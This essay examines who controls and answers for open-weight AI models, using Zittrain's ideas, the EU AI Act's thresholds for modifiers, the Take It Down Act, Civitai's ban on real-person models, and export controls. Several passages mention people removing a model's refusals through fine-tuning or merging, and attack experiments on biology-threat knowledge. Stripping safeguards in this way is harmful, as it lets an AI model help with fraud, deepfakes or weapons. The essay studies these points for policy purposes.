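American social media companies have long relied on a 1990s federal law that makes most unlawful posts the responsibility of the people who wrote them. Harvard Magazine asked Zittrain whether AI companies could make the same argument. He replied that a model's output is hard to call third-party content because it originates with the company. He also noted that AI companies defend training on other people's books and web pages by saying that their models turn the material into something new. It would be awkward for a company to make that defense and also argue that somebody else wrote the output.

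Zittrain expects AI companies to argue, as online platforms did, that being responsible for everything a model produces would make the model too expensive to run, and that models benefit society even though people can misuse them. He no longer finds the platforms' argument convincing. He thinks businesses worth billions should be able to pay to find and limit unlawful content, and to pay damages when they fail.

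Zittrain's 2006 principle fits this case less well. He excused PC makers largely because other people had written the harmful programs. Microsoft, for example, didn't write the viruses that ran on Windows. But Heron's weights generate much of the content of a fraudulent e-mail, even though a user asked for it and another person removed the refusals. Heron's developer therefore has a somewhat weaker excuse than Microsoft had.

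His remark about origin fits hosted models best, since the company that trained the model also runs it. He didn't extend it to open weights, where the answer probably depends on what later people changed. If an unaltered copy of Heron answers an innocent question by inventing a criminal record for a real vet, the falsehood originates in the developer's weights. If someone has fine-tuned Heron on lies about that vet, it originates mainly with that person. The 2006 principle can cover both cases if "control" includes control over what the model learned as well as the power to stop people using it. The developer of an open model would then still carry less liability than a hosted provider, but more than Microsoft carried for other people's programs.

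### How EU law treats open models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also gives open developers lighter duties, within limits. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it expects to apply the rules, but don't cover liability law. The Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore determine who must document a model and manage its risks, not who must compensate a victim.

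Most of the duties fall on a model's "provider", broadly the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. Offering a model as a free download counts as supplying it if the download is part of a commercial activity. If Heron's developer uploads Heron to someone else's repository, the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations (1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

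A provider normally has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their products;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

Providers of qualifying open-source models do not have to provide the documentation, give information to other companies or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, publish the weights and certain information about the model, and not monetise it. Open weights alone may not be enough. For example, Llama 3.1's licence might not qualify because it has a special condition for very large companies.

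The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate models with similar capabilities or impact. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission won't remove a model from this category merely because its provider has added safeguards. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, since other people can remove the safeguards.

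Below this level, the exemption broadly follows Zittrain's idea that openness should reduce a maker's burden, but above it the possible harm outweighs the benefit of openness. Some duties will still be awkward for open developers, who may learn of a serious incident only if a victim or journalist tells them.

Responsibility can also pass from the developer to a company that uses its model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider, so these duties fall on it instead of the developer.

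### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU AI Act doesn't define when someone who alters a model becomes responsible for the new version. The European Commission treats them as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

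Take a model with 7 billion weights, slightly smaller than Heron, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At about six calculations per weight for each token, the training took:

6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^23

This is enough to make it a general-purpose model, but only about one sixteenth of the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. The threshold for a modifier is one third of the total, or 2.1 × 10^23. Now suppose the veterinary college fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens, roughly as much text as 750 novels:

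6 × 7 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^18

The college is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so only the number of tokens differs. To become a provider, the college would need to train on more than a third of 15 trillion tokens, or over 5 trillion.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the European Commission substitutes a third of 10^23 for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. The college would still be almost 8,000 times below the lower figure. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. In its guidelines, the Commission likewise acknowledges that few modifications may qualify now, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

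A modifier who does cross the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on the additional duties.

#### What the compute test misses

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models equally, and it expects modifications that reach the threshold to change a model significantly. But some small modifications also matter a great deal. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the longest attacks used 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. For the 7-billion-weight model above, the threshold is almost 17,000 times the compute that training of that length would use. Merging a model with one that doesn't refuse requests can involve no new training, in which case it adds nothing toward the threshold.

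A series of changes can also escape the test. If four people in turn each add training worth 20 per cent of the original, the final model has had 80 per cent more training, but none of the four has passed the one-third threshold. The test can also apply too broadly. A company that trained the model on another 6 trillion tokens of ordinary business documents would become a provider even if the result was no more dangerous.

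A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because the amount of computing doesn't show how the new data changed the model. To cover a fine-tune on 100 million tokens, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by 50,000. The new threshold would then cover the veterinary college along with anyone who used the same amount of text to remove refusals.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a small modification had significantly changed a model's capabilities or risks. That flexibility would help in a flagrant case, but it would leave modifiers less certain of their obligations. A hobbyist who publishes models may fall outside these rules, since they cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

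For models with systemic risk, the rule probably leaves more work for the original developer. The Commission makes those who modify a model extensively responsible because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect the risks. This implies that the developer should consider smaller, predictable changes itself, and removing refusals is among the most predictable.

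### Can a licence bind later users?

Developers can prohibit harmful uses in a model's licence, but the prohibition may not bind people who later obtain the model. In *From Software to Models*, Beldiman (2026) seriously doubts that copyright protects trained models. If it doesn't, conventional open-source licences may be invalid or unenforceable when developers apply them to AI.

Whether copyright protects a model's weights matters because a copyright licence gives permission for something the owner could otherwise forbid. Suppose the licence for Heron, an open-weight model, prohibits fraud. Anna accepts the licence on the developer's website, downloads Heron and posts a copy elsewhere, where Ben finds it. If copyright protects the weights, Ben also needs permission to copy them, and the developer can make that permission conditional. If it doesn't, the developer may be able to sue Anna for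 breaking the licence agreement, but Ben never accepted that agreement.

Even a valid licence would be difficult to enforce against Ben. The developer would have to find him and prove that his model came from Heron. Because uploaders often put looser licences on derivatives, he may never have seen the original terms. A licence is more useful against an established company, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. A licence also can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. The developer may disclaim all responsibility for how Heron behaves, but a fraud victim who never used Heron hasn't accepted the disclaimer.

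Beldiman attributes the popularity of open licences to their commercial benefits. Collaboration can produce good results quickly and cheaply, and companies gain from outsiders' improvements. Companies can get both benefits without stopping misuse, which may be why developers keep using licences that might do little to prevent it.

### The Take It Down Act

Lawmakers can avoid many of these difficulties by prohibiting a particular harm however someone causes it. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers real photographs and AI forgeries. Prosecutors don't have to show where a model came from or who altered it.

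Prosecutors believe Strahler was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison on September 8. The sentence also covered cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which he had admitted. The federal law still made a difference because, as Cole points out, Ohio has no law specifically about deepfakes.

IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* (2026) explains that the Act also imposes duties on websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) says platforms must give people a way to request the removal of intimate images, and must remove them and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. That wording has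 the same weakness as a search for exact copies of a model, because a slightly altered image is no longer identical.

That month the agency wrote to major platforms, including Meta, Reddit and TikTok, to remind them of the law. It then warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools digitally undress people in photographs. The FTC (2026) said they appeared to be breaking the law by not giving victims a way to request removal. The companies could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September, the FTC invited victims to report platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

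The letters to the nudify companies show a limit of the Act. The FTC objected that the companies had no removal process, but it didn't tell them to stop offering the tools. The removal duty covers photographs and videos, so it probably wouldn't help a woman remove a downloadable model that someone had fine-tuned to depict her. She could have each published image taken down, but anyone with the model could make another.

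CyberScoop reports that experts question whether the FTC has enough resources and what it will prioritize. Cole also writes that free speech advocates fear people will use the 48-hour rule to get lawful material removed. A platform with little time to judge a complaint may find it safer to delete the material first.

The Justice Department has also acted against publishers. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes how the department took over the sites' domains. Seizing a domain can make a collection of images harder to find without affecting the models that produced them.

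Minnesota has gone further and tried to prohibit "nudification" technology. SpaceXAI sued to block the law in July 2026. In another Techdirt post, Masnick (2026) criticises both the company and nudification apps but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. The same image model can remove clothes from a photograph or help a shop design new ones, so lawmakers who ban the technology have to separate the two uses in advance. The Take It Down Act avoids this problem by targeting publication and threats, so victims can use it only after someone has published an image or threatened to.

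## Where can firms and governments still intervene?

Even after a developer loses control of a model's weights, people often rely on other organisations to find the model, run it, sell access to it or publish what it produces. Each of these organisations is a control point, meaning that it can observe, refuse or stop an activity. A refusal matters most when the user can't easily do without the organisation. Anyone who wants to run Qwen3.8-Max will almost certainly have to rent hardware, but someone who already has a small image model on a laptop doesn't need another organisation until they publish a picture.

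| Control point | What it can see | What it can stop | What escapes | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Files, descriptions, uploaders and download counts | Downloads from its own pages | Private copies, and uploads elsewhere | Harmless models may disappear too |
| Registry for running models locally | Which models people install | Easy installation by name | Files that people find elsewhere and load by hand | Novelists and security testers lose convenient access |
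| Rented computing | The customer's account and, if the provider runs the model, each request | Large jobs or particular requests | Anything that fits on a home computer | Identity checks and less privacy |
| Payment firm | Who is selling, and how much they take | Card payments to a site or seller | Free sharing and other ways to pay | Lawful artists may lose income |
| App store | The app and how it behaves in review | New listings, and sometimes installed apps | Websites and PC programs | Delays and mistaken refusals |
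| Public procurement | What bidders disclose | Sales to public bodies | Private use | Higher prices and replacement work |
| Likely target | The attack or the published image | Some of the damage, whatever the model | Harm done before the defence works | Extra checks and mistaken removals |

### Hosting sites and registries

Hosting sites can delete models without knowing who uses them, but they mostly act separately. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models that openly advertised harmful uses and found 23,947 entries, counting copies separately. Their definition of "harmful" covers anything that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, including unauthorised versions of cartoon characters. Only 935 entries were for imitating real people.

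About 41 per cent of the entries were copies from other sites. All 8,318 entries on CivArchive, which publishes no content rules, came from elsewhere. It listed 997 models that were no longer available on Civitai, the popular model-sharing site they came from.

CivArchive depends on sites that do have rules. It linked to files on Hugging Face for 2,099 of its entries, and Wang and colleagues traced these links to 942 repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. Sixty-two per cent of the repositories had no model card, and another 18 per cent had a blank one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad models, and people are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it does.

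Investigating 424 accounts would be easier than investigating millions of models, but deleting whole repositories would be crude. Two repositories held the same 9,982 files, of which the researchers had identified 365 as harmful, so deleting either one would remove about 26 other files for each file they had identified. Wang and colleagues suggest that hosts instead share the hashes of models they remove, though this would catch only exact copies.

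Programs for running models at home fetch them by name from catalogues called registries. If a registry removed a family of models that lack safeguards, developers would have to find the file and load it themselves. This wouldn't stop a determined person, but 10a Labs recorded growth in applications after one registry became popular, which suggests that many developers use whatever is easiest to install.

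### Rented computing

A company that only rents out computers normally knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, but not what their models produce. A company that runs the model for its customers can read each request and refuse it. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of their harmful entries available from two companies that run models this way, with all but two of the entries at Runware. Neither company publishes usage figures, so the number of entries doesn't show how many images people made.

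Civitai once used such a provider, OctoML. According to *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, by the technology news site 404 Media, OctoML generated images on Amazon's servers from the prompts that Civitai's users typed. OctoML executives said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". After 404 Media's investigation, both companies introduced new measures to stop abuse. They could do so because every request passed through OctoML, which doesn't happen when people make images at home.

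Developers can sometimes use this dependence to enforce their own terms. Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from July 31, 2025. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its image generator on July 30. People who had copies of those models on their own computers could still use them.

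Rented computing is therefore a much better control point for the largest language models than for small image models. This is somewhat reassuring because the largest models are also the most likely to give serious help with weapons. But strict checks on customers would also affect lawful users, such as the Ethiopian clinics if they rented hardware to retrain Heron.

### Payment firms and the Civitai ban

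Civitai's ban on models of real people shows that payment firms can have a large but blunt effect. Hawkins and colleagues explain that before the ban, the site prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context" but did not explicitly prohibit models of people who hadn't consented. Because the rule focused on what visitors could see on the site, a model with innocent sample images could comply and still be used to produce intimate images on someone's own computer. In a survey of 221,304 items on Civitai, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804, or about 15 per cent, were adapters designed to imitate real people.

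In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment processors. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made such content harder to find.

A complete ban followed a month later. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, announced that the site would remove every model and image based on a real person, famous or private, however innocent the content. This included fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Uploaders would briefly keep access to their own models before removal. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* dates the announcement to a Friday, which would be May 23, the same day Civitai's card processor stopped serving it, according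 to LA Weekly.

Civitai gave two reasons for the ban. It needed to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies, and it faced stricter laws, including the EU AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed. The payment companies probably influenced the timing and breadth of the ban more than the laws did. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images, so it gave Civitai no obvious reason to delete a harmless model of Harrison Ford, and platforms' duty to remove intimate images did not take effect for another year.

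#### What moved elsewhere

Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord before the ban. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Some used software to transfer models in batches. They gave the files names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists built a separate website where anyone could enter a model's old name, link or hash and get a description, sample images and a link to the copy.

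About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. Others may have been on different sites or on people's own computers. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that many users had moved to Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, but that it then restricted sexual content and models of celebrities too, also citing payment processors.

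Wang and colleagues describe an earlier rush, in which 79 per cent of the April 2025 CivArchive entries in their data were uploaded on April 24, the day after Civitai first changed its rules. They interpret this as developers migrating, but a bulk import by archivists could have produced the same pattern, because CivArchive consists of copies from other sites. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May, which suggests that most developers had not left.

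The ban made deepfake models harder to find but destroyed few of them. It probably put off casual users, who could no longer search the most popular site for a celebrity's name. No figures compare how many deepfakes people made before and after the ban, so its effect on victims is unknown. A man who trains an adapter on photographs of a former partner doesn't need Civitai, and if he uploaded the adapter, a hosting site would struggle to recognise her.

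Hugging Face could have gone further, because the archivists' search page matched the copies on Hugging Face to hashes that Civitai had used. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the copies. Its rules were also open to interpretation. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues read the rule against content published without consent as covering them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some models that broke Hugging Face's rules stayed accessible after it had removed others.

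#### The cost of payment pressure

Payment firms can pressure lawful businesses in the same way. Amber V (2026), in *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction*, reports that a Japanese subscription site suspended artists' work, including posts that were years old, over "concerns raised by payment processors". A site that needs to accept cards has little choice but to comply, even though drawings of invented characters have no real victim to protect.

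Payment firms could close the accounts of people who sell harmful models, which would affect far fewer people than threatening a whole site. Wang and colleagues found that 43 per cent of the links to outside services in model descriptions went to sites where people pay for access. One group of 668 connected models, most of them pornographic or based on copyrighted characters, advertised a custom service that had completed 914 commissions. Closing sellers' accounts wouldn't affect anyone who shares models for free.

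### App stores and public buyers

App stores can keep harmful models away from people who wouldn't know how to install one. A "nudify" app takes no technical skill to use, and Apple or Google can refuse to list it. But a developer can describe such an app as an ordinary photo editor, or connect it to a remote model that changes after the review. The same service can run in a web browser, outside the store. Stricter reviewers would catch more of these apps but would also refuse more legitimate image editors.

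Governments also have influence as large customers. The two US House committees that investigated Chinese models recommended barring those models from federal contract work. Such a rule could persuade a software company to replace a Chinese model in all its products, since maintaining a separate version for the government costs money. The rule would depend on suppliers knowing which models they use, so the committees also wanted an AI bill of materials.

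A ban based on a model's country of origin mainly addresses dependence and espionage. It wouldn't affect a fraudster who has no government contract, or a contractor using an American model with its safeguards removed. It could also be expensive for businesses that, like DoorDash, have built a Chinese model into a larger system.

### Defending the likely target

Defenders can usually act without knowing which model an attacker used. A bank, for example, can question a suspicious transfer whether a person or an AI wrote the e-mail requesting it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the debate over restricting chips gives too little attention to the points where AI interacts with the world, such as cloud services, identity systems and security controls.

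Websites can defend people against deepfakes in a similar way. In May 2026 the subscription site Fanvue introduced a procedure for anyone shown in an intimate image without consent, including an AI forgery. In its *New Policy* (2026), Fanvue promises to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, look for "substantially similar copies" and take steps against new uploads. Looking for similar copies goes further than the Take It Down Act's rule on identical copies. But the victim has to find the image first, and by then others may have seen or saved it.

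This approach places the fewest limits on people who use models lawfully, but it moves much of the cost to potential victims. Large banks can afford better security more easily than small hospitals. The approach also works less well against a new pathogen than against a cyber attack. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel therefore treat society's preparedness as a complement to technical safeguards and new standards.

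### Export controls

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or information abroad. They work by making a supplier responsible for each transfer. If Heron's developer has already published the model's weights, a person in another country can get them from any of thousands of people, who can share them without asking the developer.

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". He begins with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's hosted models.

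Other rules and proposals suggest possible chokepoints, including the moment before publication. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* confirms that the rule did not control open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The exclusion also meant that a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them for everybody. A June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats the rule's category for model weights as planned but never created.

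Chips and rented computing are more practical chokepoints because they are scarce and somebody has to supply them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), members of Congress were increasingly interested in restricting remote access to advanced computing. Such restrictions would cover a foreign developer who rents American chips without importing any. But the government was also reopening a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Controls on chips and remote access could slow the training of future models and limit who can run the largest ones, but they don't affect small models that already run on a laptop.

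Governments can also restrict particular information instead of the model. Just Security explains that US export rules cover certain technical information whether a person or an AI wrote it. Someone who sends a restricted design for a missile guidance system abroad could therefore break the law even if a downloaded model produced it. Investigators would still have to discover the transfer, and the rule would not apply to someone who used the design within the United States.

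Extending export controls to open-weight releases would require developers to check who was downloading each model. Another Just Security article argues that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

Government restrictions also raise constitutional problems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably doesn't cover weights. They nevertheless conclude that restricting open releases would be a "prior restraint", a government barrier imposed before publication, which American courts treat with great suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

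### Rules in force and proposals

The EU has the clearest binding rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They affect how developers prepare a release but don't prohibit publishing weights.

The United States had no comparable federal rule by late 2026. In November, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether it could be implemented. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials suggested restricting Chinese models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and that the industry campaigned against this. The article opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

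The committees' procurement bar was also only a recommendation, and a requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models was still under discussion. Anthropic had proposed its own measures, including tighter controls on chips and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds the company's concerns about cyber attacks credible, but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies and wouldn't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

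China regulates generative AI but has continued to allow open-weight releases. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a Chinese regulation on generative AI already commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis. He concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

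### Zittrain's remedies

Zittrain wanted to help people avoid harmful programs without giving one company the power to approve all software. In 2006 he proposed that a public-interest organisation label programs without favouring any maker. He compared this organisation to the independent laboratories that test consumer products.

A similar laboratory for AI could test Heron-Vet on veterinary questions and publish the results with the model's hash. The developer of the farmers' app could then use the hash to check that its file was the one tested. Every derivative would need its own test, which would be affordable for a few hundred popular models but not for millions.

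Existing labels depend too much on the people who upload models. Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label appeared on fewer than 12 per cent of the repositories that stored harmful files for CivArchive. An independent laboratory wouldn't rely on uploaders to admit what their models do, so the low figure isn't evidence against independent labels.

Zittrain also imagined a dashboard that would pool data from many PCs to show how many computers ran a program, how often they had to restart and whether their owners were satisfied. If a program was unknown last week and popular today, a cautious user might wait before trying it. Download counts and "likes" are the closest common equivalents for models, but they measure interest more than how a model behaves. The most popular model in Wang and colleagues' data had 19 million downloads and was designed for sexual images.

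A closer equivalent to Zittrain's idea would collect reports of what went wrong, such as how often vets corrected Heron-Vet's doses, but people who run models at home for privacy might refuse to share them. Unfortunately, the closest match is the Civitai archivists' search page. It pools information about unfamiliar files so that strangers can learn what they do, but its users are looking for the models that Civitai banned.

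His remaining proposal was a PC with a physical switch between two modes. In "red" mode it would run any software, while in "green" mode it would run only approved software, with a separate operating system and data. The veterinary college could similarly keep a tested version of Heron-Vet on the computers that hold its clients' records and try new merges on an isolated machine. Zittrain foresaw that employers might permit only green computers, which would leave fewer people to try new programs, and that somebody would have to decide what counted as green.

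Optional filters offer some evidence about switches that users control. Of the 1,141 full models in Wang and colleagues' data, only 45 included the Safety Checker, a standard filter for harmful images, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. These models were made for harmful purposes, so they are weak evidence of how ordinary users would behave, but they show that a switch does not stop someone who wants the harmful result. All of Zittrain's remedies depend on a user who wants protection, like the college, so they do little for a woman whose former partner is making deepfakes of her.

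### The danger of gatekeepers

Zittrain warned that if public-interest bodies didn't do this sorting, a few private firms would gain power and become "gatekeepers for purposes other than security". One of his examples was DeCSS, a DVD-decryption program that an American court had found illegal. Microsoft could have used the same technology that blocks viruses to stop DeCSS from running on its customers' PCs, and a government or a threat of lawsuits could have pushed it to do so.

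A shared list of banned models could expand in the same way. Hosts might begin with models that produce child abuse images, then come under pressure to add those that imitate a film studio's characters. Nearly 38 per cent of Wang and colleagues' entries fell under intellectual property infringement, so the list could grow quickly.

Some developers already use content moderation to protect their models from copying. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had put 107 unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 image models. The developers called this an anti-theft measure, since a site that strictly censors political content might delete any unauthorised copy that included the phrases.

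Zittrain also objected to a proposal from the law professor Randal Picker, who wanted developers to face legal risk if they released software that could be used for copyright infringement and kept no power to change it later. Zittrain thought this would punish open-source projects and prevent valuable uses that nobody had yet imagined. A similar rule for AI would create legal risk for almost any developer who published weights.

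Thousands of people make harmful models and far more use them, but much of the copying and storage depends on a small number of accounts. This is a good reason to involve hosts in any effort to limit public distribution. It doesn't make them the only practical place to act, because police, banks and websites can act against the harm itself without controlling the model.

Zittrain accepted some central control. He thought it might be better for Internet providers to filter out viruses than for companies to control everyone's PC remotely, and he wanted any restriction to damage generativity as little as possible. By that standard, Civitai's rule was too broad, because it removed harmless models of actors along with those used for intimate deepfakes. A rule against models that people advertised or used for intimate images would have been narrower. But Civitai would have had to sort through tens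 of thousands of models, and its prospective payment partners had given it a week.

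## Are open-weight models heading for the lockdown Zittrain predicted?

Open-weight models have not so far been locked down, at least by the route Zittrain described. He expected frightened users to give up open technology for closed products, but in 2026 businesses were adopting open-weight models widely, and more than 200 companies and other organisations signed a letter defending them. The best evidence for his fears comes from hosted models. In June 2026 a government letter led Anthropic to switch off two of them for every customer. Nobody could switch off weights that people have already downloaded, but openness could still end if the few companies that pay for new base models stopped releasing the weights.

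### What Zittrain predicted

In 2006 Zittrain argued that repeated security scares could gradually make consumers value stability over openness. Companies and regulators already had their own reasons to control what people ran on their computers, and this change in demand would help them do it. He thought this made a closed future "not merely possible, but likely". Computers would become easier to use for their makers' intended purposes, but amateurs could no longer tinker with them. Post, commenting on the article, called security the "crucial lever" in the argument because it would influence both consumers and governments.

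Zittrain's prediction is hard to refute. He set no deadline, and his 2008 book allowed for either one disastrous attack or a long series of smaller problems as the trigger. He also hoped people would act early enough to prevent a lockdown. If PCs are still open in 2026, he may have been wrong, people may have heeded him, or the lockdown may just be late. It is easier to check his proposed mechanism, that fear of abuse drives users to closed products and that companies and regulators follow.

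### How the prediction fared for PCs and phones

Apple opened the iPhone to outside developers in July 2008, soon after Zittrain's book came out. A blog post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2008) joked about "the dangers of writing futurist technology books" but also complained that developers could distribute their apps only through Apple's store.

Adam Thierer, a critic of Zittrain who wrote for the blog Technology Liberation Front, argued in 2010 that people could have plenty of both tethered appliances and open devices. Thierer liked to tinker with his own phones, but he thought it perfectly rational for some buyers to prefer stability, and he noted that Zittrain himself carried an iPhone. He also pointed to how much outsiders had built on Apple's tightly controlled platform.

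The security writer Adam Shostack, in *Generativity, Emergent Chaos and Adam Thierer*, agreed that open and closed devices could coexist but denied that this was the best of both worlds. Someone who spends $1 million developing an accessory can recover the cost by adding $1 to the price if a million people buy it, but would have to add $100,000 if only ten did. Customers who switch to closed devices therefore make it less worthwhile to invent things for open ones, even if nobody bans anything.

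Zittrain had called Android "a canary in the digital coal mine" in an article for the Financial Times. Android users could install any code they liked, and he wondered whether that freedom would survive if bad apps stopped people from making calls. In a 2011 essay on his blog, Future of the Internet, he acknowledged that Android had a substantially larger market share than the iPhone. But he was still worried, because Apple had brought the App Store model to the PC by opening a store for the Mac. In the version MIT Technology Review published as *The Personal Computer Is Dead*, he described an "unprecedented shift of power" from users and software developers to the companies that make operating systems.

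Both sides were partly right. Most people now carry a phone whose maker vets much of its software, which is roughly what Zittrain feared. But ordinary PCs still run programs that nobody has approved, and closed phones did not replace them. Convenience probably did as much as fear to make closed phones popular, so their popularity is weak evidence for Zittrain's claim that fear would drive people to closed devices.

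### Signs that AI is closing

Meta's change of course is the clearest sign that open-weight releases could dwindle. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. As Nolan (2025) recounts in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, he also gave a business reason: giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to its models.

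By July 2025 he was more cautious. He still wanted to share the benefits of "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, but he expected it to raise new safety concerns and said Meta would have to choose carefully what to release. He had already said on a podcast the year before that a big enough change in capabilities might make openness unsafe, so this was not a complete reversal. Meta's later flagship, Muse Spark, is closed, and in July 2026 the company began selling access to it.

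This only partly fits Zittrain's account. Zuckerberg cited safety, but there is little sign that Llama's users had asked Meta for something safer. His 2024 business reason for open release had also weakened, because a company that sells access to a model can lose customers by giving the same model away. Safety and business both favored less openness, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much each mattered.

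Political pressure fits the theory better because it comes from governments worried about security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", and by late 2026 two House committees wanted Chinese models out of federal contract work. But that pressure falls mainly on Chinese models, and some of the same politicians want more American open-weight models to replace them.

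### Signs that it is not

Chinese companies kept releasing strong models throughout 2026. At the end of June, Axios reported that their open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's hosted models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). In July, Moonshot AI released a version of Kimi with 2.8 trillion weights.

Businesses are using such models heavily. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, cites a report by Mozilla, where he is chief technology officer, which found that 79 per cent of developers build with open models. By Mozilla's estimate, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4 per cent of the money. If so, they earn about a twelfth as much as closed models for the same amount of work:

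(4 ÷ 33) ÷ (96 ÷ 67) = 0.08

Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and the "third of the work" figure depends on how one measures work. The revenue gap is easy to believe, though, because companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash can run a downloaded model without paying its developer.

Many of these users see openness as a source of stability. Zittrain's consumers had to choose between an open PC that might catch a virus and a closed device that worked reliably. For a company choosing an AI model, a hosted model can suddenly change or disappear, while a downloaded one stays the same until the company replaces it. So the desire for reliability that Zittrain expected to push people towards closed products can push businesses towards open weights.

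### The industry letter of July 2026

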